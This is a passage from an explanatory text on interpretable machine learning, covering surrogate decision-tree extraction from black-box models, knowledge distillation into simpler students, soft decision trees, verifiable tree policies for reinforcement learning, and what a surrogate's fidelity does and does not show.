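| Ordinary tree's accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Extracted tree's accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Extracted tree's fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Questions in ordinary tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Questions in extracted tree | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
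| Conditions in extracted tree | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the ordinary ones on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter dataset. The m-of-n questions explain only part of this. On heart disease, a program that uses such questions but learns from the true labels reached 74.6%, compared with 81.8% for TREPAN. So most of the gain probably came from the network, which could label as many extra cases as TREPAN needed. A modern search for optimal trees might have narrowed the gap, because C4.5 builds trees greedily.

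On protein coding, the extracted tree has 10 questions and the ordinary tree has 155, but the 10 questions contain 36 conditions. On the promoters, the extracted tree has more than twice as many conditions as the ordinary one. Craven and Shavlik used these counts as a stand-in for comprehensibility and didn't test the trees on people.

### Which inputs to invent

A surrogate's fidelity depends on which inputs the auditor samples. Craven describes sampling uniformly from all possible inputs, which is meant to make the tree equally faithful everywhere, including on cases that never occur, or sampling inputs that resemble real data, which makes it most faithful where real cases are common. TREPAN takes the second approach because a small tree often can't imitate a network everywhere.

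Realistic inputs are hard to generate. TREPAN models each feature separately, using the frequency of each value for categorical features and a smoothed curve for numeric ones. Drawing age and years of employment independently will sometimes produce a 19-year-old who has worked for 30 years. The network will label this example, and the label will influence the tree.

TREPAN reduces this problem by estimating the distributions again further down the tree. Once a question has separated out the applicants under 25, the program can model years of employment from their records alone, so it stops generating 30-year careers for them. But fewer records reach the lower nodes, and an estimate from a handful of people may be worse than one from everybody. TREPAN therefore uses the local estimate only if a statistical test shows that it differs significantly from the estimate higher up the tree.

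Sometimes the auditor can use real cases instead of inventing them, even if nobody knows their true outcomes, because the black box supplies the labels. Craven's examples include uncharacterized DNA sequences and a robot's saved sensor readings.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fit a mixture of Gaussians, or bell curves, to all the features together. Each Gaussian describes a cluster of similar cases. One cluster might contain young people with short careers and another older people with long ones. The features vary independently within a cluster, but the mixture preserves some of the relationship between age and years of employment.

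This kind of distribution also makes it easy to draw inputs for a particular node. The questions on the path to the node limit each feature to a range, such as an income between $20,000 and $40,000. The program calculates how much of each cluster lies within all the ranges and picks a cluster at random with probability proportional to that amount. It then draws each feature from the part of that cluster's bell curve inside the range, so every input it draws reaches the node.

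Breiman and Shang's earlier "born-again" tree method draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node. If one input in 1,000 gets there, collecting 1,000 usable inputs takes about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues found their own trees more faithful than born-again trees at every size they tried on two problems. Their trees also did better than CART, which used only the existing records, in all 12 further comparisons. Some of the margins were small, such as a fidelity of 0.957 against 0.945 for a random forest that diagnoses breast cancer.

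Those two figures are F1 scores, which suit problems where one answer is rare. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged cases that are positive and the share of positive cases that the model flags. To measure fidelity with F1, the researchers count a case as positive if the black box classifies it as positive.

Bastani and colleagues also proved that their trees converge as the number of inputs grows. Let T* be the tree the method would build with unlimited inputs, and T the tree it builds with n inputs at each node. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an n large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, T and T* give the same output on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. The proof assumes that the input distribution is smooth and bounded, and that no two questions tie for best.

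T* is still a greedy tree of limited size, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it agrees with the black box. In the seasonal-loan example, the greedy program wouldn't have chosen a better first question even with a million more borrowers in the same proportions.

### What readers found in a diabetes model

Bastani and colleagues tested their method on a random forest that classifies patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. The forest used 384 features, including diagnoses, prescriptions and age. They extracted a 31-node tree and compared it with a rule list that another program had produced.

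Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning answered five questions about each model. One question was whether otherwise healthy patients over a certain age would be at high risk, and another was which group of patients a stop-smoking programme should target. Students answered significantly more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the rule list.

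Students using the rule list did worst on a question about its conditional structure. To answer correctly, they had to notice that only the first three lines mattered for patients who took arthritis medication, and 65% did. With the tree, 91% got the corresponding question right. In a rule list, each "otherwise" depends on all the rules above it, while a tree shows the relevant branch.

These students answered questions about the tree and the rule list, not the forest. To find out whether the answers also held for the forest, Bastani and colleagues ran it on many invented patients. They could check four answers from the tree and four from the rule list this way. All four from the tree were correct for the forest, as were three from the rule list.

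Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree gave a low diabetes risk to anyone with one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal infection of the nails. The researchers asked a physician, who knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes risk. After examining the tree, the physician suggested that people with such a diagnosis were more likely to have seen a doctor in the past year, who might have advised them on how to lower their risk. The records fit this explanation, since patients in the same group with no previous visits had a higher risk than patients with one.

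If a hospital used the forest to decide who needs preventive care, it might drop the care for patients whose risk was low only because they had been getting it. A ranking of features by overall importance wouldn't have revealed the problem, because none of the diagnoses in that part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most important features. One of them, abdominal pain, has a correlation of about +0.01 with high risk across all patients but −0.10 among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

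The forest was a poor model, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the true outcomes. In the data, 11.8% of the patients had diabetes. If the share was the same in the test data, a rule that put everyone at high risk would have scored 0.21. A doctor who learned to predict this forest would therefore know little about who gets diabetes. The pattern of unrelated diagnoses is still worth knowing about, because it is statistically significant in the patients' records as well as in the forest.

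The second problem used a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The best action shouldn't depend on the cart's position, but the extracted 15-node tree showed that the controller used it. The researchers think this happened because the training simulation always began from a similar place, so position and speed were closely related. The controller might therefore fail from a different starting point. Students did about as well with this tree as with a set of rules for the same controller.

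### Getting the same tree twice

An auditor who repeats the extraction with new invented inputs may get a different tree, even though the black box hasn't changed. Suppose income and debts make almost equally good first questions. Chance differences between two batches of inputs can decide which one comes first, and every question below it may then change. *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation* (2016) argued that overfitting is no longer a concern when the auditor can query the model freely, but that she should still make sure that repeating the extraction gives the same tree.

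Bastani and colleagues measured how much the tree extracted from the diabetes forest changed from one run to the next. They extracted ten trees, compared them in pairs, and counted how often nodes in the same position had the same feature and cutoff. With 2,000 inputs per node, 52% of the nodes matched, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 inputs per node, the figures were 67% and 25%.

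Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, turned stability into a rule for how many inputs to generate. At each node, their program compares the best question with each of its rivals and estimates the probability that a fresh batch of inputs would favour the rival. If these probabilities add up to more than a limit α, it generates more inputs. When there is one rival, the number needed is

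n′ = n × (Z_α / Z_p)²

where p is the current probability of a different choice, and Z_p is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. Suppose 10,000 inputs leave a 25% chance of a different choice, and the limit is 10%. Then Z_p is 0.67 and Z_α is 1.28, so the program needs about 36,000 inputs. The closer the two questions are, the more inputs it takes to separate them. If the gap between their scores is half as large, it takes four times as many.

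The researchers tried this on a random forest with five features, extracting a tree from it 100 times. When they allowed up to a million inputs per node, all 100 trees had the same structure. With lower limits, they got several different structures. The trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time on average, and raising the limit barely changed this. A tree can therefore have high fidelity even if another run would produce different questions.

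They also applied the method to a questionnaire for severe depression, using the answers of 836 people to 88 questions. The extracted tree needs at most five answers from a patient, and a psychiatrist can follow it by hand. Its results are 90% consistent with those of the original procedure, which used all 88 questions and a random forest. The same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs, which used up to 500,000 invented patients for a single question.

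A stable tree may still leave out much of what the forest does. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the forest's predictions still varied within each of the tree's end points by more than chance would explain. In both of their case studies, the tree reached its maximum depth while such variation remained. They also kept the forest fixed, so the results don't show whether a forest trained on different patients would lead to the same tree. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) extends the approach from trees to other readable models, including rule lists and mathematical formulas.

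*Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Lu and Lee, 2025) proves that the cutoff chosen for each question in the tree approaches the best one as the number of inputs grows, provided that there is a single best cutoff, the inputs are drawn uniformly from the whole range, and the program searches greedily. An earlier version of the paper, *Distillation Decision Tree* (Lu and Lee, 2022), states that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many inputs make it about ten times smaller.

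With a finite number of inputs, small errors near the top grow further down the tree, because each cutoff determines which inputs reach the next question. Lu and Lee therefore choose each question about 100 times, with new inputs each time, and keep the most common result. In a simulation with nine questions, eight used the same feature in every run, and the ninth used the same feature in 97% of runs.

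Choosing questions this way is slow, so the method does it only for the few at the top, which people are meant to read. An ordinary program grows large subtrees below them to keep the predictions close to the black box's. On a dataset of 506 house prices in Boston, the typical error on new cases was about $3,300 for a random forest, $3,900 for the tree extracted from it, and $5,000 for an ordinary tree. The $3,900 figure is for the whole extracted tree, including the large subtrees. A person can read the top questions, which account for about 75% of what the tree explains, but can't run the whole tree by hand.

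Uniform sampling also produces branches that apply to few or no real records. According to the Boston tree, a house with seven or more rooms in a poorer area can cost less than a smaller house in a richer one, but only 1.2% of the real records are such houses. Two branches of a tree that Lu and Lee extracted from another black box contained no real houses. They advise readers to check how many real records support a branch before drawing conclusions from it.

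### Fidelity and size together

For some black boxes, a tree can have perfect fidelity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or boosted ensemble can be converted into a single tree that gives the same output for every input, and that this tree can be made as small as possible. But even the smallest tree may be huge. If nine trees each ask one yes-or-no question about a different feature and then take a majority vote, a person can run the forest in a minute, but the smallest equivalent tree with one condition per question has 252 end points. With TREPAN's m-of-n questions, one question would be enough: "are at least five of these nine conditions true?" Even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard.

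An auditor who wants a tree she can run therefore usually has to accept some disagreement. She has many methods to choose from. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 of them in *Interpreting Random Forests*, using 11 simulations and 67 benchmark datasets. They measured how closely each method's output matched a forest of 500 trees and how many questions, conditions or weights it used. Where possible, they required every end point to cover at least a tenth of the training records, which limits a tree to ten end points and nine questions.

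No method was best for every task. For predicting numbers, trees with a linear formula at each end point came closest to the forest on 23 of 28 datasets. These trees needed few questions, but counting questions leaves out the weights in the formulas. A tree with four questions and five features in each formula has 25 weights, though a reader needs only five of them for any one case. For predicting categories, the best method on average was an ordered list of rules taken from the forest's own branches.

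The method that produces the smallest trees builds a new tree from questions that resemble the forest's. In the simulations, its trees had only two to five questions, but they generally didn't match the forest's outputs best. More questions don't guarantee a better match. Another method picks the existing tree most like the rest of the forest. In one simulation, this tree typically had 671 questions but matched the forest's predictions worse than the trees from any other method.

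Mairhöfer and colleagues mainly report how the methods ranked, not how closely each one matched the forest. They also trained an ordinary tree on the true outcomes, without using the forest's predictions. In a simulation of faulty digital displays with 200 training cases, this tree agreed with the forest more often than any of the surrogates did. They trained the surrogate trees only on the forest's outputs for the training records, without the extra inputs that TREPAN generates, so the surrogates had little advantage over an ordinary tree when records were scarce.

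Auditors can now have a language model choose the inputs as well. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model investigated 32 medical risk models by running them on inputs it chose, and wrote a surrogate for each. It took a median of 16 minutes and 12 calls to its calculator per model. Measured by R², its surrogate was more faithful than a human analyst's for 28 of the 32 models. Its surrogates differed from the original models by an average of 0.126 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's. For a patient with a risk of 20%, an error of 0.126 would give about 22%, and an error of 0.186 about 23%. The language model's surrogates were least faithful for neural networks, with an average R² of 0.923, although the researchers had expected tree-based models to be the hardest to describe.

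## Mimic learning: training a simple student on a complex model's outputs

In mimic learning, developers train a simple model, the student, on the outputs of a complex one, the teacher. TREPAN did this in 1995 to get a readable decision tree from a neural network. In most of the work that made the method popular, though, developers wanted students that used less memory and ran faster, and didn't care whether anyone could read them.

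### From compression to readability

In the early 2000s, the most accurate models were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of smaller ones, too large for a hearing aid and too slow for a search engine. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) showed how to replace an ensemble with a small, fast model that imitates it. The neural networks that replaced the ensembles had about a thousandth as many parameters.

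In 2014, Ba and Caruana used the same approach to test whether deep neural networks need many layers. They trained a deep network, then trained a shallow one to reproduce its outputs. Some of the shallow students were as accurate as the best deep models without having more parameters, although shallow networks trained on the original labels did worse. Depth had apparently made the function easier to learn, but a shallow network could still express it. Shallow students don't do this well on every task. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) reports that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, students need several layers of image filters to be accurate, however good their teacher is.

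Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its other common name, distillation. They observed that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameters, which makes it hard to see how a different kind of model could hold the same knowledge. They suggested thinking of knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. On this view, the student could be any model that reproduces the mapping, including a decision tree. Their own students were neural networks, which are no easier to interpret than their teachers.

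### Why a score teaches more than a label

Suppose a bank's network estimates that one applicant has a 0.98 chance of repaying and another has a 0.55 chance, and the bank approves both. A student trained on the decisions gets the same label, "yes", for both applicants. A student trained on the scores, known as soft targets, can learn that the second applicant only just passed. If the applicants differ only in that the second has made a late payment, the scores show that it lowered the network's estimate by 43 percentage points, while the identical labels suggest that it made no difference.

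The true outcomes are even less informative about a single case. A borrower with a 0.55 chance of repaying either repays or defaults, and it takes about 100 similar borrowers to estimate that chance with a standard error of five points. The teacher supplies its estimate of the chance with every record. If it estimates 0.55 when the real chance is 0.70, the student will learn that error.

The simplest way to train on scores is to minimise the squared error

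L = (1/n) Σ (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))²

where f(xᵢ) is the teacher's score for case i and g(xᵢ) is the student's. If the scores are probabilities, this loss pays little attention to differences near 0 and 1. A score of 0.98 means a 2% risk of default and 0.998 means 0.2%, but the squared difference between them is only 0.0003. Caruana and his collaborators therefore had students match the logits, the numbers that a network converts into probabilities in its last step. With two possible outcomes, the logit can be the log-odds, which are 3.9 for 0.98 and 6.2 for 0.998. The squared difference is then 5.4.

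Hinton and colleagues instead soften the probabilities. If a network's logit for class i is zᵢ, its probability for that class is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose a network looks at a photograph of a BMW and produces logits of 10 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, so a student hardly notices the last two. At T = 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%, and the student can learn that a car looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot.

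The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to T = 1 afterwards. If the true labels are available, its loss can combine them with the soft targets:

L = α × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − α) × H(y, q₁)

Here p and q are the teacher's and student's softened probabilities, y is the true label, and q₁ is the student's prediction at T = 1. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ, which is lowest when q equals p. Raising the temperature shrinks the soft targets' effect on training in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² compensates for this. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with α close to 1. At very high temperatures, their method becomes equivalent to matching logits with squared error.

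They tested it on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained only on labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected the student's general bias against answering 3, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the teacher's scores for images of other digits included how much each one resembled a 3.

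Another of their results matters more for readable students, because a tree that a person can run is even smaller than the student network they tested. When they cut that network to 30 units per layer, too few to capture everything in the teacher, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. They suggest that a very small student may do better if its training ignores the classes to which the teacher assigns the lowest probabilities.

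Soft targets also help less when nearly all the teacher's probabilities are close to 0 or 1. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that such probabilities hardly differ from labels.

### 398 children in intensive care

In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) used mimic learning to get models that doctors could interpret. They had records of 398 children at Children's Hospital Los Angeles whose lungs were failing to supply enough oxygen. Each record had 27 fixed facts, such as the diagnosis on admission, and 21 measurements for each of the first four days on a ventilator. Leaving out two first-day measurements that were always zero gave 109 inputs. About 13% of the values were missing, and the researchers filled them in with averages or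 the most common value. The main task was to predict which children would die within 60 days, and 80 of them did.

The teachers were three kinds of neural network: an ordinary one, an autoencoder, which first learns to reconstruct its inputs from damaged copies, and a recurrent network, which reads the measurements day by day. The students were boosted trees. In the more direct of two procedures, the researchers

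1. trained a network to predict death from the inputs and the true outcomes,
2. recorded the network's risk score for each child, and
3. trained boosted trees to predict that score from the original inputs, with the smallest squared error.

The other procedure adds a model in between. The researchers

1. trained the network as before, but recorded the values in its last hidden layer,
2. trained a logistic regression to predict death from those values, and recorded its risk score for each child, and
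3. trained boosted trees to predict that score from the original inputs.

Neither procedure gives the student the hidden values as inputs, so its rules use measurements a doctor knows, such as airway pressure on the second day. Once the student is trained, the hospital no longer needs the network.

The table shows how well each model ranked the children by their risk of death, measured by AUC. The figures are averages over five rounds of five-fold cross-validation.

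| Model | AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree trained on outcomes | 0.597 | 0.081 |
| Logistic regression trained on outcomes | 0.689 | 0.068 |
| Boosted trees trained on outcomes | 0.723 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with logistic regression | 0.746 | 0.068 |
| Recurrent network | 0.773 | 0.062 |
| Boosted trees imitating the recurrent network | 0.767 | 0.059 |
| Boosted trees imitating the autoencoder with logistic regression | 0.779 | 0.066 |
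| Single trees imitating the various teachers | 0.668 to 0.714 | 0.068 to 0.087 |

The best student did slightly better than the recurrent network, but the difference of 0.006 is about a tenth of a standard deviation. It was also the best of six students, so some of its lead may be luck. Each test group had only about 16 children who died. The safest conclusion is that boosted trees can roughly match the networks on these data, and that they probably do better with soft targets than with the outcomes alone. But on a second task, about time on the ventilator, boosted trees that imitated the recurrent network did worse than boosted trees trained on the outcomes, with an AUC of 0.736 compared with 0.763.

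However, the successful student was too large for a doctor to run by hand. It had up to 100 trees, each three questions deep, with up to 800 end points in total. Working out one child's risk could mean answering 300 questions and adding up 100 numbers. Che and colleagues interpreted the model by displaying its most important tree and ranking the inputs by importance. The importance scores add up to 1 across all the inputs, and the best student's top four totaled only 0.135. Knowing that the first day's oxygen ratio scores 0.036 doesn't let a doctor work out any child's risk.

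A single tree would be easier to follow. Soft targets raised the AUC of single trees from 0.597 to between 0.668 and 0.714, but single trees still did worse than boosted trees trained on the outcomes. The single trees could also be large, because the researchers let each one grow until every leaf contained only identical scores. Few children would have exactly the same score, so a tree trained on 318 children could have nearly 318 leaves.

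The paper also measured only how well the students predicted death, not how closely they agreed with their teachers. Two models that rank the children in the same order have the same AUC. The best student's AUC was 0.033 higher than its teacher's, so it must have ranked some children differently, but the paper doesn't show how many. These differences matter a great deal if doctors read the student to understand the network, but not if the hospital only uses the student to make predictions.

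*Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) gives an example from image recognition in which students' accuracy revealed little about the rest of their behaviour. Two students matched the baseline's accuracy to within 0.1% but scored 4.7% to 15.9% lower on measures based on heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influence a prediction. A student that gave more weight to the true labels did better than the baseline on some of these measures.

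### Trees with soft decisions

Instead of combining many trees, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, made a single tree more flexible. An ordinary tree sends each case left or right. In a soft decision tree, node i sends it right with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ))

The node multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant bᵢ, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function σ. A larger β makes the decision sharper. Each end point holds a fixed probability for each class. The probability of reaching an end point is the product of the probabilities along its path.

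Because small changes in the weights change these probabilities smoothly, training can adjust the whole tree at once instead of choosing one question at a time. It minimises the cross-entropy between the target and each end point's probabilities, weighted by the chance of reaching that end point. The target combines the true label with the teacher's prediction. An extra penalty encourages each node to send about half the cases each way. Without it, some nodes sent almost all cases in one direction and stopped learning.

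A soft tree with eight levels of questions recognised 94.45% of handwritten digits when trained on labels and 96.76% when trained on soft targets, closing about half the gap to the teacher's 99.21%. Soft targets also raised accuracy from 78.6% to 80.6% on positions from the game Connect 4, and from 78% to 81% on a dataset of letters, still far below the teacher's 95.9% on the letters.

These trees are partly readable. The weights of a node form an image, and one node separated 3s from 8s based on whether there was ink in the two places where the open ends of a 3 would join to make an 8. In Connect 4, the first node separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

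Running the tree by hand is hard. Each digit has 784 pixels, so one path through eight nodes takes 6,272 multiplications. Frosst and Hinton use the prediction of the most probable end point, and a reader can't always find it by taking the likelier branch at each node. Suppose the first node sends a case right with probability 0.6 and the next node on that side splits it evenly. The two end points there each have probability 0.3. If the node on the left splits the case 90 to 10, one of its end points has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the tree uses that one. Averaging all the end points is slightly more accurate, but then every node in the tree affects every prediction.

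More recent studies show the same trade-off. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), a soft tree chose the right category about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for an ordinary tree and 98% for a neural network. But the soft tree had 445 parameters, nearly as many as the network, and the paper acknowledges that it offered little or no interpretability. In *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, Shamir (2025) released free software that displays what each node has learned, using a heart failure model as the example. He also added a version in which each node receives the outputs of the two nodes above it, which gives a reader more to keep track of.

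Another way to make soft trees readable is to keep them small. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) describes students with 3 to 31 decision nodes that imitate a heating controller. Training a full tree all at once was unstable because a change near the top altered the task of every node below. With enough nodes, a tree built step by step and allowed to become lopsided came closer to the teacher's performance than a full tree of the same size.

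### Making the teacher easier to imitate

All the students so far imitate a teacher that developers trained without any regard for them. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, changed the teacher instead. Neural networks with very different parameters can be equally accurate, and some of them may be easier to imitate with a small tree. The researchers' method, tree regularisation, steers training towards those by minimising

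Σ Loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ × Ω(W)

where W stands for the network's weights, and Ω(W) is the average number of questions per case in a tree that imitates the network. To compute Ω, a program fits a tree to the network's current yes-or-no predictions, prunes it, and runs the training cases through it. The researchers chose average path length over the number of nodes because a tree can be quick to use for most cases and still need many nodes for a few unusual ones. The penalty therefore reduces the work of a single prediction, but doesn't directly limit the size of the whole tree.

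Training a network depends on knowing how the loss changes when a weight changes slightly. Ω doesn't provide this, because a slight change usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally alters it abruptly. So the researchers trained a second, much smaller network to estimate the path length from the weights. They trained it on weights from recent versions of the main network and on random weights, after computing the true path length for each set. The estimate changes smoothly, so it can replace Ω during training. Even with this extra work, training took less than twice as long as with an ordinary penalty.

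They tested the method on data from 11,786 patients with sepsis and 53,236 with HIV, and on speech recordings. On the sepsis data, when the imitating tree had an average path of 2 to 10 questions, networks with the tree penalty had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks with ordinary penalties on large weights. The tree-penalty networks usually also did better than decision trees trained directly on the outcomes. In a test on artificial data, an AUC near 0.9 required an average path of 10 questions with the tree penalty and more than 25 with the other penalties.

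Unlike Che and colleagues, Wu and colleagues reported fidelity. Across 12 prediction tasks, the tree agreed with its network on 81% to 93% of test cases. Wu and colleagues consider trees with an average path of up to 25 questions small enough to simulate by hand. A path of 25 questions takes about 77 operations by Slack and colleagues' count, so simulating it by hand is possible but slow.

A sepsis specialist examined two of the trees. It made sense to him that the tree for mechanical ventilation used measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital surprised him because it gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk and others with organ failure a low one, which led to hypotheses about what the data had left out. But death in hospital was the outcome with the lowest fidelity, 81% for a similar network, so the strange branches may have come from the tree rather than the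 network.

*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) extends the method to separate regions of the input space. Experts can use their knowledge of the subject to define the regions, and the network only has to be easy to imitate within each one.

Later work on exact conversion helps explain why the teacher needs simplifying. A program can turn some neural networks into trees that give identical outputs, but according to *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), a complete conversion produces too many nodes to be practical. The paper's method builds only the branches that the data use and adds others when new cases need them. Its nodes also use weighted sums of the inputs, which take longer to work out than single comparisons. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a way to extract a tree in polynomial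 time by using the network's internal values as well as its outputs. This speeds up the search, but a small tree still can't faithfully reproduce a network that doesn't behave like one.

It is easier to convert a tree exactly into a network than a network into a tree. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a tool that distils a network into a tree and can also convert a user-written tree into an equivalent network. A tree with k questions becomes a network whose first layer has 2k units, one for each possible answer.

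### Control policies that a computer can check

A policy is a model that chooses an action in each situation, such as which way to move the paddle in the video game Pong. Each action affects which situations come next. If a student tree learns only from situations its teacher reached, one small mistake can therefore lead it to a situation it hasn't been trained to handle. An earlier method, DAgger, solves this by letting the student choose the actions. The teacher then labels each situation the student reached with the action the teacher would have chosen, and the student trains again on all the data so far.

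Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a measure of how much each situation matters. Their method, VIPER, gives situation s the weight

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total future reward if the teacher chooses every action from here on, and Q(s, a) is the total if the first action is a and the teacher chooses the rest. The minimum is over all possible actions, so the weight is the future reward lost by taking the worst action now. When the ball is far away, the worst move might reduce a future reward of 20 to 19.9. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, it might reduce it to 15. VIPER would then draw the second situation 50 times as often when it selects training data, so the tree learns more from situations where a mistake loses more reward.

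In Atari Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes got a perfect score, like its teacher, while a DAgger tree needed 7,967 nodes. Both trees used the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, not pixels. For balancing a pole on a cart, a tree with three nodes was enough: one question and its two answers. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

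These trees were designed so that a computer could prove things about them. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. The researchers wrote the rules of the game and the tree as a logical formula, then had a program search for any starting position from which the tree would lose. The program found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers added a question at the top of the tree to handle this case, ran the search again, and proved in less than five seconds that the new tree never loses.

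The teacher didn't lose from that position, so the flaw was only in the tree. Likewise, a proof about the tree doesn't apply to the teacher. This isn't a problem if the tree plays the game instead of the teacher, as the researchers intended.

It is less clear whether people can run such trees. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees aren't simulatable, because people can't carry out the computations. This seems too strong for a single move. The Pong trees had at most 16 levels, so a person could answer the questions for one move in a minute or two. But a game takes many moves, and nobody could keep 384 questions in mind at once.

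In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) criticise VIPER's developers for measuring interpretability by the number of nodes, since a person doesn't visit every node, and for treating trees as more interpretable because a computer can check them faster. They distilled about 40,000 policies and rewrote each as a plain list of calculations. To match Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability, they measured how long a computer took to choose one action and how many bytes the program occupied. No type of model offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task. Running time has the same weakness as an operation count, though, because multiplication is easy for a computer and hard for a person.

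The loss in performance also depends on the task. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees limited to size 1,024 scored 488 at balancing a pole, and their teacher scored 500. On a simulated spacecraft landing, the trees beat their teacher by 233 to 149. On two walking and running robots, they earned about half as much reward as the networks. The researchers then pruned the trees to make them easier to read. *SPOT* (2025) optimises small tree policies, and its example tree for crossing a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid is only two questions deep.

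Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extended this kind of checking to teams of five to seven drones that send each other messages. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 questions in 15 levels and chose the same action as its network 97.9% of the time. This fidelity depended on 50 features the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the drones' raw observations, it was 78.2%. A program then checked the trees against 18 requirements, and they met 16, including all five about safety. The estimated chance of a collision was 0.3%, under the limit of 1%.

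Here the networks control the drones, and the trees only approximate the networks. At 97.9% fidelity, a tree and its network would disagree about four times in a flight of 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal therefore also simulated the original networks, and the results differed from those for the trees by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the networks are safe in similar conditions.

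Some researchers use policy trees for explanation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils a policy into a tree with DAgger, then uses the tree to describe the policy's behaviour to a language model, which explains it in words. For robots that work from camera images, *ConceptTree* (2026) trains a tree on concepts that a neural network extracts from each image. As with other concept models, a person can work out only the last step, the tree, by hand.

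## What agreement with the original model proves

Auditors usually want a surrogate to explain the original model's decisions as well as predict them. If a tree that imitates a bank's network rejects an applicant because of her debts, the auditor would like to conclude that the network rejected her for the same reason, and usually cites the tree's high fidelity as evidence. But a tree with high fidelity could still differ from the network on the cases that matter most, or reach the same outputs in a different way.

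### What a fidelity figure leaves open

If the bank makes 10,000 decisions, a surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with the black box on 500 of them, and all 500 could fall in one small group. Suppose 500 applicants are self-employed. The black box refuses all of them, while the surrogate doesn't consider employment and approves them all. The surrogate's fidelity could then be 100% for employees and 0% for the self-employed.

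Programs that penalize a model's size tend to leave small groups out. With 10,000 decisions and a penalty of 1% for each end point, a group of 80 applicants, only 0.8% of the total, can never justify an end point of its own. *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes a similar problem for any single model of a mixed population: the largest group dominates the fit, and a trend across the whole population may even reverse within each subgroup.

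High fidelity doesn't guarantee similar accuracy either. Suppose a black box makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with 90% accuracy, and a surrogate has 90% fidelity. The black box is wrong 100 times, and the surrogate disagrees with it 100 times. If the surrogate disagrees exactly where the black box is wrong, it is right every time. If it disagrees only where the black box is right, it makes 200 errors and its accuracy is 80%. In general, with black-box accuracy a and fidelity φ, the surrogate's accuracy on yes-or-no decisions lies between |a + φ − 1| and 1 − |a − φ|.

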